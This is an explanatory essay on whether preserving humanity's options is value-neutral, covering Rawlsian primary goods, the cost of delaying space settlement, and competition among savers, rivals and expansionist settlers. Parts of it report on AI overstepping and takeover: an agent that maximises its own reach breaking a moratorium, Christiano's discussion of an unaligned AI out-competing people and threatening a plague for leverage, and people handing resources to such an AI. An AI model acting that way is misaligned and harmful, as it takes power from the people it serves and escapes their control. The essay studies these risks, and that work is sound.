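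MacAskill's essay introduces primary goods using Rawls's earlier definition, as things that rational people want whatever else they want. The societal version is therefore open to the same objections that Rawls changed his theory to answer.

Rawls's 1988 essay *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* also rejects the charge that his view is arbitrarily biased towards individualism, and separates neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. A just state can avoid aiming to favour any religion or philosophy of life. But its institutions will inevitably influence which of these gain or lose followers, and Rawls thought it impracticable to try to cancel that influence. An advocate of option preservation can similarly reply that they did not adopt the aim to help the founders, and that any policy would have helped somebody.

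Basing the goods on need suggests that some amount is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, one of Rawls's principles secures for everyone "a guaranteed minimum of all-purpose means". Rawls denied that his theory required continual economic growth, and he allowed that a just society could stop accumulating capital. By analogy, humanity may need peace, knowledge and free discussion to make good choices about its future, and these may take far more resources than it has today. But the argument gives no reason to keep acquiring resources once that need is met, so it supports the protective reading better than the maximising one.

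The reply also relies on a moral ideal that not everyone shares, of people who can revise their values. Kis describes an old-fashioned conservative who accepts that his beliefs may be wrong but thinks that too much public criticism would destroy the tradition he values, so he wants a few prudent thinkers to examine it privately. A society that guarantees free speech so that everybody can reconsider their values isn't neutral, because it has already decided against him, perhaps rightly.

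Finally, Rawls's tolerance of unequal effects is harder to defend when the effects are permanent and foreseeable. A religion that loses followers in a free society may win them back, but a wilderness that has been mined can never be untouched again. Advocates of option preservation cannot easily dismiss this as a side effect, because they object to other policies for making some futures permanently impossible.

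### Four claims about usefulness

People who say that resources are useful for almost any goal could mean several things:

1. **Resources help every value.** Whatever people want, they can achieve more of it if they have more resources of their own.
2. **They help every value equally.** No value gains more than another.
3. **They harm none.** No value does worse because society as a whole has more.
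4. **They are worth their cost to each.** Every value gains more from the resources than it loses through the work, risk and delay of getting them.

Neutrality of effect requires much more than the claim that resources help. That claim is nearly true, but it has exceptions. A larger income doesn't help a monk keep a vow of poverty, because he values restraint. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that people with very different worldviews agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but they don't accept this as a good reason to expect agreement about what is ultimately good.

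Resources are less clearly useful to people who believe that nobody should ever use a certain mountain. No machine can make the mountain more untouched than it already is. These people might still want money for rangers and lawyers, but they need that protection only because others can reach the mountain. If everyone's resources grow together, both rangers and miners get better equipment, and the mountain may be in more danger than it was when everybody was poor.

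Resources are much less likely to help different goals equally. The villagers gain nothing from resources beyond 10 units, while the founders keep gaining up to 1,000. Nagel's objection concerns another difference, unrelated to quantity. Some people want to live in a particular kind of society, which no individual can buy, while others want things they can obtain for themselves.

A later exchange about communal life addressed the claim that resources harm nobody. Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, argued that critics who accuse liberal states of favouring individualistic ways of life misinterpret liberal theory. In the passage that Kis discusses, Kymlicka says that socialists who can't persuade enough people to join them will find it hard to start a socialist community, but that this difficulty comes from other people's free choices and doesn't show that the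 distribution of primary goods was biased.

Kis replies with a model of how free choices can destroy something that nobody chose to give up. In a village, people who have a surplus give some of it to those who are short, and expect the same in return. When a market opens, some of them sell part of their surplus instead. Each assumes that the others will keep giving, so that help will be available after a bad harvest. Because they all assume this, the giving stops. People who are short now have to borrow to survive, which leaves them without a surplus to share in later years. The villagers have lost their network of mutual help by freely using a new option. Kis thinks it would be a mistake to restrict ownership to protect communal life, but he denies that the market's success shows that people preferred the market.

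Growth can also be bad for people who care how they compare with others. Suppose a family has 20 units of a village's wealth and the other families together have 80. Growth doubles the first family's wealth to 40 and triples the rest to 240. The family can now afford more of almost anything, but its share has fallen from 20% to about 14%, which is a loss if it cares about its standing. Growth can't raise every family's share, because the shares must add up to 100%.

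Rawls assumed that the people choosing principles of justice are not motivated by envy or a desire to dominate others. It is easier to accept setting aside a family's wish to look down on its neighbours than setting aside the views of people who think large inequalities are unjust. These people also care how much some have compared with others, so a technology that makes everyone richer but widens the gaps may be a loss by their standards.

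The downsides of acquiring resources also depend on people's values. The villagers would refuse growth at even a tiny risk of disaster, but the downsides can differ even without any risk. A mine that has to run every day of the week is worse for people who hold one day sacred than for those who don't. The people who want the mountain left alone object to the mining itself, and no output could make it worthwhile to them.

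The societal primary goods can also conflict with one another. A technology may bring material abundance but raise the risk of catastrophe, and we can't work out from a list of goods how much risk to accept for more abundance. Rawls had a similar problem, since people with different values may want different mixes of primary goods. Kis describes how Rawls reduced this problem by ranking his principles strictly, so that nobody may trade basic liberties for more equal opportunity, or fair opportunity for a better distribution of income. Humanity could likewise put safety before abundance. This would suit the villagers, but the founders would object to giving up a hundredfold gain to avoid a slight risk.

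Low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war are closer to neutral than abundance is, because a catastrophe would be bad according to most values. But people who mainly want to prevent suffering may care a great deal about what a safe civilisation goes on to do.

### Three more modest defences

A defender could concede that option preservation isn't neutral in its effects and claim only that no alternative is more neutral, since stopping growth favours the villagers and choosing a utopia favours whoever designed it. Every policy does help some values more than others, but some policies can be more partial than others. Suppose some people want to build towns on ten equally good sites, and others want one of those sites left wild. Building on all ten gives the second group nothing, while building on nine gives them everything they want and still gives the builders 90% of what they want.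 Saying that no plan is perfectly neutral doesn't explain why the tenth town should outweigh everything the second group wants.

A general test of which policy is most neutral is harder to find. One proposal is to choose the policy under which the worst-off people bear the lightest burden. Kis objects that this begs the question when the burden is a matter of values. How much the loss of a wild place wrongs somebody depends on whether wild places matter in the way they think, which is what people disagree about. This objection counts equally against confident claims that option preservation is biased and confident claims that no policy is less biased.

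Another defence is that people can leave unwanted resources alone. This extends Rawls's point that nobody has to accept more than they want. It works for private possessions, such as money in a bank account that the monk never touches. It fails when a value requires everyone to refrain, because a single mining company can destroy a wilderness. It also fails for villagers whose neighbours have stopped giving, because they can avoid the market only by going without help.

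The case for neutrality also fails for people who want an option closed. Few opponents of slavery would be satisfied with a society that held no slaves but preserved its ability to enslave people. Most want slavery to be as hard to restore as possible. Like the Russian nobleman, they consider an option dangerous even when it is unused.

The remaining defence is that if growth produces enough, the winners can compensate the losers and still come out ahead. This works well when the losers want something money can buy and the winners actually pay. But paying in resources assumes that the losers value more resources, which many of them deny. The villagers already have all they can use, and two families that both want to be the richest can't both be paid enough.

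Some losers would accept a guarantee instead, such as a treaty that keeps the mountain wild for ever. That may be fair, but it permanently removes a future that the builders' descendants might have wanted. An agent following the maximising reading would count the treaty as a loss unless it made other futures possible. Under the protective reading, the agent would leave the mountain alone for now, because mining it would make an untouched mountain permanently impossible. But it might also oppose a treaty that nobody could ever repeal, which would leave the people who love the mountain without the permanent protection they wanted.

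## Does preserving humanity's options call for expansion into space or for delay?

The dispute over the wild mountain also arises on a much larger scale in space, which holds nearly all the matter and energy anyone could ever use. Most of it lies outside the solar system and has no owner.

On the maximising reading, humanity may lose possible futures by waiting to claim galaxies. The protective reading gives reasons both to expand and to delay. A galaxy that drifts out of reach is lost permanently, which seems to be the kind of loss this reading rules out. But the first claim on a galaxy may also be permanent, and the people who make it may not yet know what they want the galaxy for. So it matters how fast galaxies are moving out of reach and how soon somebody might claim them.

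### How much does waiting lose?

The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and on the standard model of cosmology the expansion is accelerating. A ship bound for a distant galaxy has to cross a gap that grows during the journey, and if the galaxy is far enough away, the gap grows too fast even for light to cross. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) puts the current limit of our reach at 16.5 billion light years. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, fewer than 5% of those in the observable universe.

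The region of the universe we could ever reach has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years. Measured by the present distances between galaxies, that radius shrinks by about one light year a year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. On average, about three galaxies become unreachable each year.

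The first two rows below use that yearly rate, and the others use Ord's own figures. The last column shows by what proportion the chance of successful settlement would have to rise to make up for the delay.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Rise in the chance of success that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000002% | 1 in 50 million |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 1 in 500,000 |
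| 1 million years | 0.02% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 million years | 2% | 1 in 50 |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 1 in 4 |

Even a long reflection of a million years, the longest that MacAskill has suggested, would reduce what humanity can reach in space by about a five-thousandth. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that the relative loss is what matters, and he therefore rejects "a grand strategy of haste".

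Losing 300 galaxies per century of delay is a huge loss in absolute terms, but what matters is how it compares with the benefit of waiting. Someone who values every galaxy equally should give up 300 of them to remove a one-in-50-million risk of losing all 20 billion, because that risk amounts to an expected loss of 400 galaxies.

Faster ships could also make up for a late start. The number of galaxies a ship can reach grows with the cube of the distance it can travel. A ship at a tenth of the speed of light can go only a tenth as far as light can, so it can reach only a thousandth as many galaxies. Ships that are 1% faster can reach about 3% more galaxies, which makes up for a delay of roughly 150 million years.

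For some purposes, it might even be better to save resources for later. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the same energy might support a trillion times as much computation, though he treats this as an upper bound because there may be no hardware that works in such cold. A civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible might therefore wait to use its resources, but it would still have to collect them before cosmic expansion carried them out of reach.

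All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density, but recent surveys cast some doubt on this. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, reports that three years of galaxy measurements, combined with data on the oldest light in the universe, favour a departure from the standard model. Under one simple model of fading dark energy, the data imply a 93.8% probability of conditions that would eventually make the universe stop expanding and collapse. That probability depends on the model and its starting assumptions, and *Effective Phantom Dark Energy* (2026) cautions that the evidence varies in strength between methods and is not yet conclusive.

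If the universe's expansion stopped accelerating for good, Ord's limit on the number of reachable galaxies would disappear, and so would this reason to hurry. If the universe were instead going to collapse, there would be a deadline, but with the collapse 10 billion years away, a century's delay would use up only a hundred-millionth of the time left.

### Lives that never begin

Besides putting galaxies out of reach, delay wastes the light of the stars we could still reach. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated this loss in human lives. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, contains 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, each star might power 10⁴² computing operations a second, while simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each lives for about a century, every century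 of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for each second.

Bostrom also gives a more cautious estimate for readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person. Assuming ten billion biological humans around each star, he still puts the loss at more than ten trillion lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom sums up the duty of a total utilitarian who assumes that these lives would be worth living as "Minimize existential risk!" He argues that reducing this risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1% of that time, the same expected loss as adding one percentage point to the risk that settlement never happens. A century's delay wastes one ten-millionth of the time, so it is worthwhile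 if it reduces the risk by more than one in ten million.

Bostrom extends the argument to anyone who gives every good life full weight, however many others there are and however late it comes. The founders want as many flourishing communities as possible, so they are among those with the most reason to be patient about when expansion starts. But by safety Bostrom means the probability that settlement will eventually occur, so deciding never to settle space would count as a failure. The founders could therefore accept a moratorium of ten thousand years more easily than a permanent nature reserve.

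Waiting can be dangerous too. At the steady risk of 1% per century that Ord used as an illustration, a century on Earth would reduce the expected future by 1%, which is 500,000 times the loss from the expansion of the universe. Settlement might reduce such risks. Ord compares a civilisation spread over many worlds to a species, which can outlive any one of its members. So there is a reason to expand even on the protective reading, at least as far as a few independent settlements.

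Keeping options open gives much less reason to send ships everywhere at once. Ord notes that ideological conflict or war could spread between settlements while they remain in contact. Settlements too far away for contact would be beyond anyone's help or supervision. A ship leaving now could travel at most 8.2 billion light years and still be able to return or send a message home. Only about 2 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies lie within that distance. People on Earth could never learn what settlers had done in the rest, and so could not ask them to stop.

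### The fear of rivals

A group can lose resources to a rival much faster than to the expansion of the universe. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that another group will claim everything within reach. For a group that counts only its own options, the expected loss from waiting a year is then 50 million times the loss from the universe's expansion. For humanity as a whole, a claim by one group of people doesn't put any galaxies out of reach, although far fewer people may have a say in what happens there.

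The nearest large source of energy in space is the Sun. By Ord's figures, it gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, of which the Earth intercepts about 2 × 10¹⁷, or one part in two billion. In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill argues that a country or company could use this energy to turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority without fighting anybody.

On Earth, a leader that has fully developed its own territory can't keep growing in the same way unless it acquires what others own, so slower rivals have time to catch up. In space, it can use its first solar collectors to power the construction of more. The power collected would have to double about 31 times to go from all the sunlight that reaches Earth to the Sun's whole output.

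Suppose two equally competent countries each double their solar collectors every year, and each keeps whatever it reaches first, until all of the Sun's output is claimed. If one starts a year before the other, it always has twice as many collectors and ends up with two-thirds of the output. With a three-year head start it gets 89%, and with seven years it gets 99%.

This result depends on the head start, because two countries that begin at the same time and grow at the same rate keep their initial ratio. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* describes the same uncertainty about whether a country with 60% of the world economy could seize more than 90% of the solar system's resources. If it couldn't, space might let a country lock in dominance it already had, but wouldn't create that dominance.

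In a discussion of the online post *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one commenter expects the first builder of a swarm of solar collectors to have a good chance of a decisive strategic advantage, unless AI has already settled the matter. According to an economic argument described in another comment, an actor with more than half the world's resources could keep increasing its share through growth alone, if it didn't trade. Both are opinions about an untested future, but the second is a reason to doubt that restrictions on space would be enough to prevent domination, because domination might not require expanding into space.

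Fear of rivals is still a far stronger reason to hurry than the physical losses from delay, because a side that waits alone may lose nearly everything. But rivals can agree to wait, and if they all do, only the physical losses remain. Racing could also waste much of what they hope to win.

No treaty would bind civilisations that might exist elsewhere, but competition from them would add little to what humanity would lose by waiting a century. If humanity and another civilisation expanded towards each other at close to the speed of light, and humanity started a century later, their meeting point would be only about 50 light years closer to Earth, on a journey of perhaps billions of light years.

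### Waiting by agreement

In the 2025 essay, MacAskill proposes measures aimed at such an agreement. He would delay large-scale extraction and settlement, and restrict attempts to grab resources beyond Earth. The restrictions could ban owning or using certain kinds or quantities of resources, or require approval from many countries before anyone claims anything. Weaker versions include shared norms and non-binding bilateral agreements like the Artemis Accords.

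The rules could expire after a set time, as MacAskill also recommends for new institutions on Earth. They could also take effect only when AI begins to improve explosively fast, or when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Separate rules could cover objects in orbit, the rest of the solar system and everything beyond it. For the last of these, he suggests a clause in new laws that would make interstellar travel conditional on international agreement, or allow it only for verified scientific purposes.

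A dormant rule might be easier to agree on because nobody would have to give anything up yet. MacAskill says that governments don't seriously discuss how to govern large-scale expansion, presumably because they think it extremely unlikely within the next few decades. He says the United States is very permissive towards private extraction, and that it is unclear which private uses would violate the Outer Space Treaty. The treaty refers repeatedly to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although the other bodies in the solar system contain vastly more resources than the Moon.

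Early commercial projects could set precedents in the meantime. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* reports that several large technology companies have announced plans for AI data centres in orbit, where sunlight is stronger and more constant. These projects would use a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, but MacAskill advises choosing norms for small projects that would still work well for enormous ones. For example, letting whoever arrives first keep what they use might be harmless for one satellite but disastrous for a swarm of them around the Sun.

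He presents these ideas as possibilities that nobody has examined deeply, and expects many of them to prove misguided. The obvious difficulty is enforcement, since a country that ignored a moratorium could claim the Sun while most others respected it.

If the agreement holds, both readings of option preservation can support it for a long time. The protective reading favours it because the agreement prevents premature claims without ruling out settlement. An agent maximising humanity's reach should also accept it if waiting ten thousand years raises the chance of success by even one part in 500,000. The readings conflict over a permanent ban, which this agent would usually oppose, as with the permanent treaty for the mountain. They also conflict if the agent is maximising its own reach, because it then has a reason to break the agreement as soon as it safely can.

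### Who pays for the delay?

Delaying expansion into space by ten thousand years would be a trivial wait on a galactic timescale, but everyone alive today would die long before it ended. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom considers a "person-affecting" utilitarian, who cares about people who exist now or will exist anyway, and doesn't count it as a loss if other possible people never exist. If nobody alive today could live long enough to benefit from space, human extinction would be bad on this view mainly because it would cut an average of about 40 years from each existing life. Bostrom places that loss in the same broad range as poverty and disease, so reducing the risk of extinction would be very important but would not override all other concerns.

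The view favours faster settlement more strongly if medicine might keep some people alive today living until then. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1%. Someone who takes that chance seriously has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that people will die of old age during the wait. It is less clear how much the survivors would gain from astronomical wealth. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means, but suggests that future technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers.

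He returned to the question 23 years later, this time about AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would either kill everyone at once, with probability x, or reduce the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it raises average life expectancy if

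(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below about 97% is acceptable by this standard. If success would extend the average only to 60 years, the limit falls to 33%.

The calculation adds up years of life and ignores who gets them. It would also justify killing 97% of people today so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years instead of 40. Few people would accept that, so a higher average can't be enough to justify the gamble.

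The paper's main results are about when to launch rather than whether to. When safety research steadily reduces the risk, the best delay is typically a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. If progress is very slow, an early launch can also be better, because waiting achieves little. In many scenarios, Bostrom prefers developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study. If each further year of life matters less than the one before, the best delay is somewhat longer.

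Bostrom does not treat these results as policy advice. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, including the growth of a totalitarian system to enforce it. A preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that he set aside the analysis that gives weight to future generations. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

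A simpler example shows how far people's interests diverge. Suppose launching a new technology now has a 20% risk of killing everyone, and ten years of safety work would reduce that risk to 5%. Suppose also that each person's yearly risk of dying is constant and that nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime.

| Whose prospects | Chance of benefiting if people launch now | Chance if they wait ten years |
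|---|---|---|
| Somebody who can expect 60 more years | 80% | 80% |
| Somebody who can expect 5 more years | 80% | 13% |
| Future settlers of the reachable galaxies | 80% | 95% |

Waiting is best for the settlers and terrible for the person with five years left. The healthy person has the same chance either way, but would probably also enjoy some or all of the ten years before the launch. Bostrom likewise finds that people who are old, sick or poor should usually prefer an earlier date, other things being equal, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst-off generally strengthens the case for speed.

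People who discount the future are more selectively impatient. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit a million years away is worth less than one part in 10¹²⁰⁰⁰ of the same benefit today, so no number of distant galaxies could justify a sacrifice now. But the Sun's energy might be available within decades, and people with this discount rate could be eager to capture it. In Bostrom's model, the same rate makes people more cautious about AI if success would only lengthen their lives, and can make them less cautious if success would make life much better.

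Delay therefore appeals to some people whose values are otherwise opposed. The founders can wait because the galaxies will still be there later, and the villagers can wait because they don't need the galaxies. People whose main concern is preventing suffering may be glad if expansion never happens. Those who hope to benefit in their own lifetimes, or who expect to be first if nobody stops them, are less willing to wait.

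The last two groups have very different complaints. A ban on claiming asteroids mostly disadvantages people with the means to claim them, as long as medicine can advance without the extra energy. MacAskill also proposes slowing the explosive improvement of AI, which would delay many irreversible decisions at once but might also delay cures. An 80-year-old with a failing heart could support the ban on claims and still have good reason to oppose the slowdown.

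## Do patient and acquisitive agents gain ground while the choice is postponed?

People could still save, invest and buy property on Earth during a ban on claiming asteroids. Some groups would do more of this than others and would own more by the time humanity decided what to do with space, so postponing the decision could change who gets to make it.

### A century of saving

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and both earn a return of 4% a year. The savers spend a quarter of their return and reinvest the rest, so their wealth grows by 3% a year. The spenders spend three quarters of theirs, so their wealth grows by 1%.

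| Years | Savers' wealth | Spenders' wealth | Savers' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 73% |
| 100 | 19.2 | 2.7 | 88% |
| 200 | 369 | 7.3 | 98% |

The spenders' wealth nearly tripled in the first century, and nobody took anything from them. At first they spent three times as much each year as the savers, but after about 56 years the savers were ahead in annual spending as well as wealth.

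How much the spenders have lost depends on what they want. Spenders who need only their own valley still have it, and they can trade with neighbours who want distant galaxies. But suppose the two groups must decide together whether anyone may mine the wild mountain. If wealth buys influence over the decision, the savers' view now counts for seven times as much as the spenders'. Humanity can still choose either outcome, but the spenders are much less likely to get the one they want.

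People's values affect how much they save. Kis's ascetic gives his surplus to the poor at once, so he builds up nothing. The founders can start more communities if they wait, so they have a reason to put off nearly all their spending. A machine with a discount rate near 1 may have the same reason.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The spenders could keep up by saving as much as the savers do. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers a similar response to an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what people want. Suppose such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, each can expect to end up with as much as the AI, so people can expect to keep 99% of the total. Christiano credits this argument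 to Jessica Taylor.

The argument rests on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, a term borrowed from game theory. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a matching strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence whose use they can decide later. For example, if an AI that wants paperclips would start a profitable company, people can have their own AI start one and collect the profits without yet deciding how to spend them.

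To preserve their options, people who haven't decided what they want then have to gather resources as energetically as an AI that knows exactly what it wants. If the AI starts with 1% of their combined wealth, and its wealth grows by 3% a year while theirs grows by 1%, it will hold more than half after about 234 years, well within the time Ord suggests for a long reflection.

Christiano points out, though, that a large coalition can stop a minority from doing something bad without copying it. People with 99% of the resources might do this easily in the first year but would find it much harder in the 234th.

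### What people can't copy

Christiano thinks the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to be useful, and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may learn to build clever AI without learning to make it pursue their aims. If every such AI tried to make paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for somebody who wanted paperclips.

Another problem is that people care about the present. Suppose the AI has 1% of all resources and devotes all of it to influencing the future, while people devote only a tenth of their 99%. The AI might then end up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, and suggests that a majority might reverse it by taxing savers. In the earlier example, a yearly tax of just under 2% on the savers' wealth would slow the growth of that wealth to 1%.

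Wei Dai called this "too glib" in the comments, arguing that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of what the universe has to offer if longer reflection would have convinced them to care more about the distant future. Christiano partly shared this worry, and was particularly concerned that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

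People are also easier to threaten. An AI that needs no food or clean air could threaten to release a plague, and people couldn't credibly make the same threat in return. An actor with 1% of the resources might also threaten to destroy the world unless it got half. Christiano had no firm view on how serious this kind of bargaining would be.

Dai's most general objection was that an AI that defers to its user, even when the user is mistaken, will compete badly against one that plans far ahead and has no user to consult. Christiano replied that the user would give an instruction more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than "start a car company", and the AI would use its own intelligence to work out how. Dai answered that an unaligned AI is pursuing one definite goal, so it may not be planning to gain flexible influence. Christiano agreed that the assumption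 takes it for granted that such an AI would seek flexible influence, and said he wanted to find the ways the assumption could fail.

In one of Dai's examples, a rival might use up things that people will later value to get things that are useful to itself. This is especially awkward for anyone who wants to keep options open, because people who copy the rival may destroy something before they discover that they wanted it. Dai set this objection aside because Christiano meant the approach to be temporary, with people settling how to judge such questions, perhaps within 1,000 years, before they reached most of the universe's resources. But the objection would return if people reflected for a million years, or if they could use up something rare during a shorter reflection. For example, a town that cuts down its only ancient forest to pay for solar panels gains influence it can use in many ways,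 but not to get the forest back.

### Races that everyone regrets, and rivals who enjoy them

Keeping pace can be wasteful even when it works. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates this problem from a harder one in a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on Can goodness compete*. In a wasteful race, everybody would prefer a slower pace. Suppose two civilisations will each claim 50 galaxies whether or not they hurry, but hurrying makes each burn 15 of them as fuel. Both would rather have 50 than 35, so both would agree to slow down if they could trust the agreement. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many such races, and notes a common hope that better technology will make commitments easier to trust.

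The harder problem is a rival whose values give it an advantage. Carlsmith's example is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next. Even an AI that wanted paperclips would not do this willingly, because it needs the galaxy to make paperclips. It would welcome an agreement to stop the burning, but the locusts would have no reason to agree, since they want to consume the galaxies. Copying the locusts would not help other groups either, because burning their galaxies to keep up would leave them with nothing to use.

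More ordinary values can also be a handicap. An agent that refuses to lie, or that rejects profitable methods because they cause suffering, may lose to one without those limits. Carlsmith adds that agents who reflect less might have an advantage even if they make mistakes by their own standards. A commenter on the talk applies this to space, where a race to launch the first probes could disadvantage people who want longer to think. If so, the people most committed to keeping the choice open would be among the most likely to lose their say in it.

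When questioned, Carlsmith conceded that his example was "a little cheat-sy" because he had picked the most troublesome rival from all possible value systems. He also doubts that values can be ranked by competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. When another questioner pointed out that there are no locusts today, Carlsmith replied that there is still a gradient towards them, because an agent that starts to value power a little for its own sake may gain slightly more of it, and going further may bring more.

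Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require substantial limits on competition, at least from locust-like values, but the control needed to enforce those limits alarms him.

### Can the cautious keep what they have?

Locusts matter less if their neighbours can easily defend themselves. One commenter replying to Carlsmith put the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at about 80%. On that estimate, leaving the locusts alone would reduce the future's expected value by only about 20%.

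Distance is the main reason to expect this. 80,000 Hours' *War in space* gives the example of someone in the Andromeda galaxy firing a laser at the Milky Way. The attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough that the attacker could still hit one, but a habitat that keeps changing course could be almost anywhere by then.

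*Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) describes a different difficulty for invading ships. Machinery at home can help launch them, but they have to carry the fuel to slow down at their destination. If a ship's exhaust leaves at a third of its cruising speed, the standard rocket equation requires about 20 tonnes at departure for every tonne that arrives, even at speeds well below that of light. The defenders are already there, so they don't need this fuel.

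Other comments on Carlsmith's talk give reasons for doubt. The most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge attacks. Someone with few resources might also be able to destroy everything by starting a chain reaction such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that technology for moving and tracking objects in space gives attackers the advantage over defenders. Goodman is writing about today's military competition, but that may be a better guide to the first stage of expansion, when all the rivals are still in one solar system.

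Easy defence also protects only what a group already holds. Suppose everyone agrees to leave distant galaxies unclaimed for ten thousand years, and one group secretly sends settlers. If defence is easy, nobody can remove them afterwards, so the same advantage that protects peaceful owners from locusts would reward whoever broke the agreement first.

### Selection at the frontier

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, explains how competition could shape settlers' values without anyone intending it. In his model, ships settle at "oases" such as stars, gather resources there and launch more ships. Unclaimed oases belong to whoever arrives first. A colony can launch N ships, and on average one in A survives the journey, so each colony founds N/A new ones while free oases remain.

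Suppose N/A were 2 at the front of the expansion, so that each colony there replaced itself twice. Some colonists could then launch fewer ships, but sooner, and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead of everyone else, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until no faster strategy can sustain itself, at which point N/A is 1 and each colony at the front replaces itself only once. Colonists who stopped to build a lasting civilisation would have fallen behind long before then.

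Hanson compares the result to a wildfire, which burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The settlers have infinite patience for investments whose returns keep up with the moving frontier. Judging by the model, they wouldn't leave the solar system until economic growth at home had begun to slow. Speed matters because a later wave travelling at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover only about half as much space.

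Hanson's conclusions require varied or changeable values, independent colonies and enough time for selection to work. The last condition may not hold. *Space races* notes that settlers in Hanson's model make short journeys, so selection has many generations to act on, whereas a model with long journeys has only a few. Crossing a billion light years in hops of 100 light years takes ten million stops, while a ship that flies straight to its target makes only one.

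A group that wants to build cities could also expand first and build later. Its ships needn't be noticeably slower than those of a group that only wants to spread, because an instruction to await further orders adds almost no weight. Once there are no free galaxies left to reach, the group has no reason to burn the last ones to fuel expansion. This is strategy-stealing again, and it works as long as wasting resources doesn't give too large an advantage at the frontier and the group still wants cities when it arrives.

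The wider hypothesis is that selection will favour expansionist values, both among groups within a civilisation and between civilisations. Groups that want more territory will tend to get more, other things being equal, so the direction of the effect is hard to dispute, but its size is unknown. Selection may have little to act on if groups with many different values all have reason to expand first. If a civilisation fixes its values early, selection continues only through its competition with other civilisations.

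Hanson expects selection to change what our descendants want as well as where they live. *On Evolved Values* (2021) predicts that our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will evolve to value having more descendants in a simpler and more abstract way than people do now. But in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the mix of personalities that prevails depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

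Hanson also sees a benefit in selection for patience, because people now neglect the long run and tolerate avoidable risks of extinction. *Long Views Are Coming* argues that competition will eventually produce organisations that care about the distant future and can plan for it, and that these will come to dominate. Hanson calls this a "race to the top", since each nation, firm or family can learn to plan further ahead for its own benefit, without waiting for the others.

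If Hanson is right, leaving the choice open for long enough may protect humanity's future but transfer control of it to whoever plans furthest ahead, and they may not have good aims. Hanson suggests freeing some organisations from tight human control and selecting those with better long-term views, but admits he has reservations about creating powerful entities whose preferences conflict with those of living people.

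### When waiting changes little

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the rise of farming as an example of a change that nobody chose. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over it. Assadi adds that competition can change what people value. Even if they later stop competing and choose freely, they will be choosing with values that competition has altered.

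Assadi names three conditions that could prevent this: a world government, strong coordination between many actors, or a strong advantage for defenders. Suppose each has a 50% chance of holding if the ones before it fail. The chance that none holds is then one in eight. If competition would inevitably decide the future without them, the chance that humanity fails to choose its own future is at least that high.

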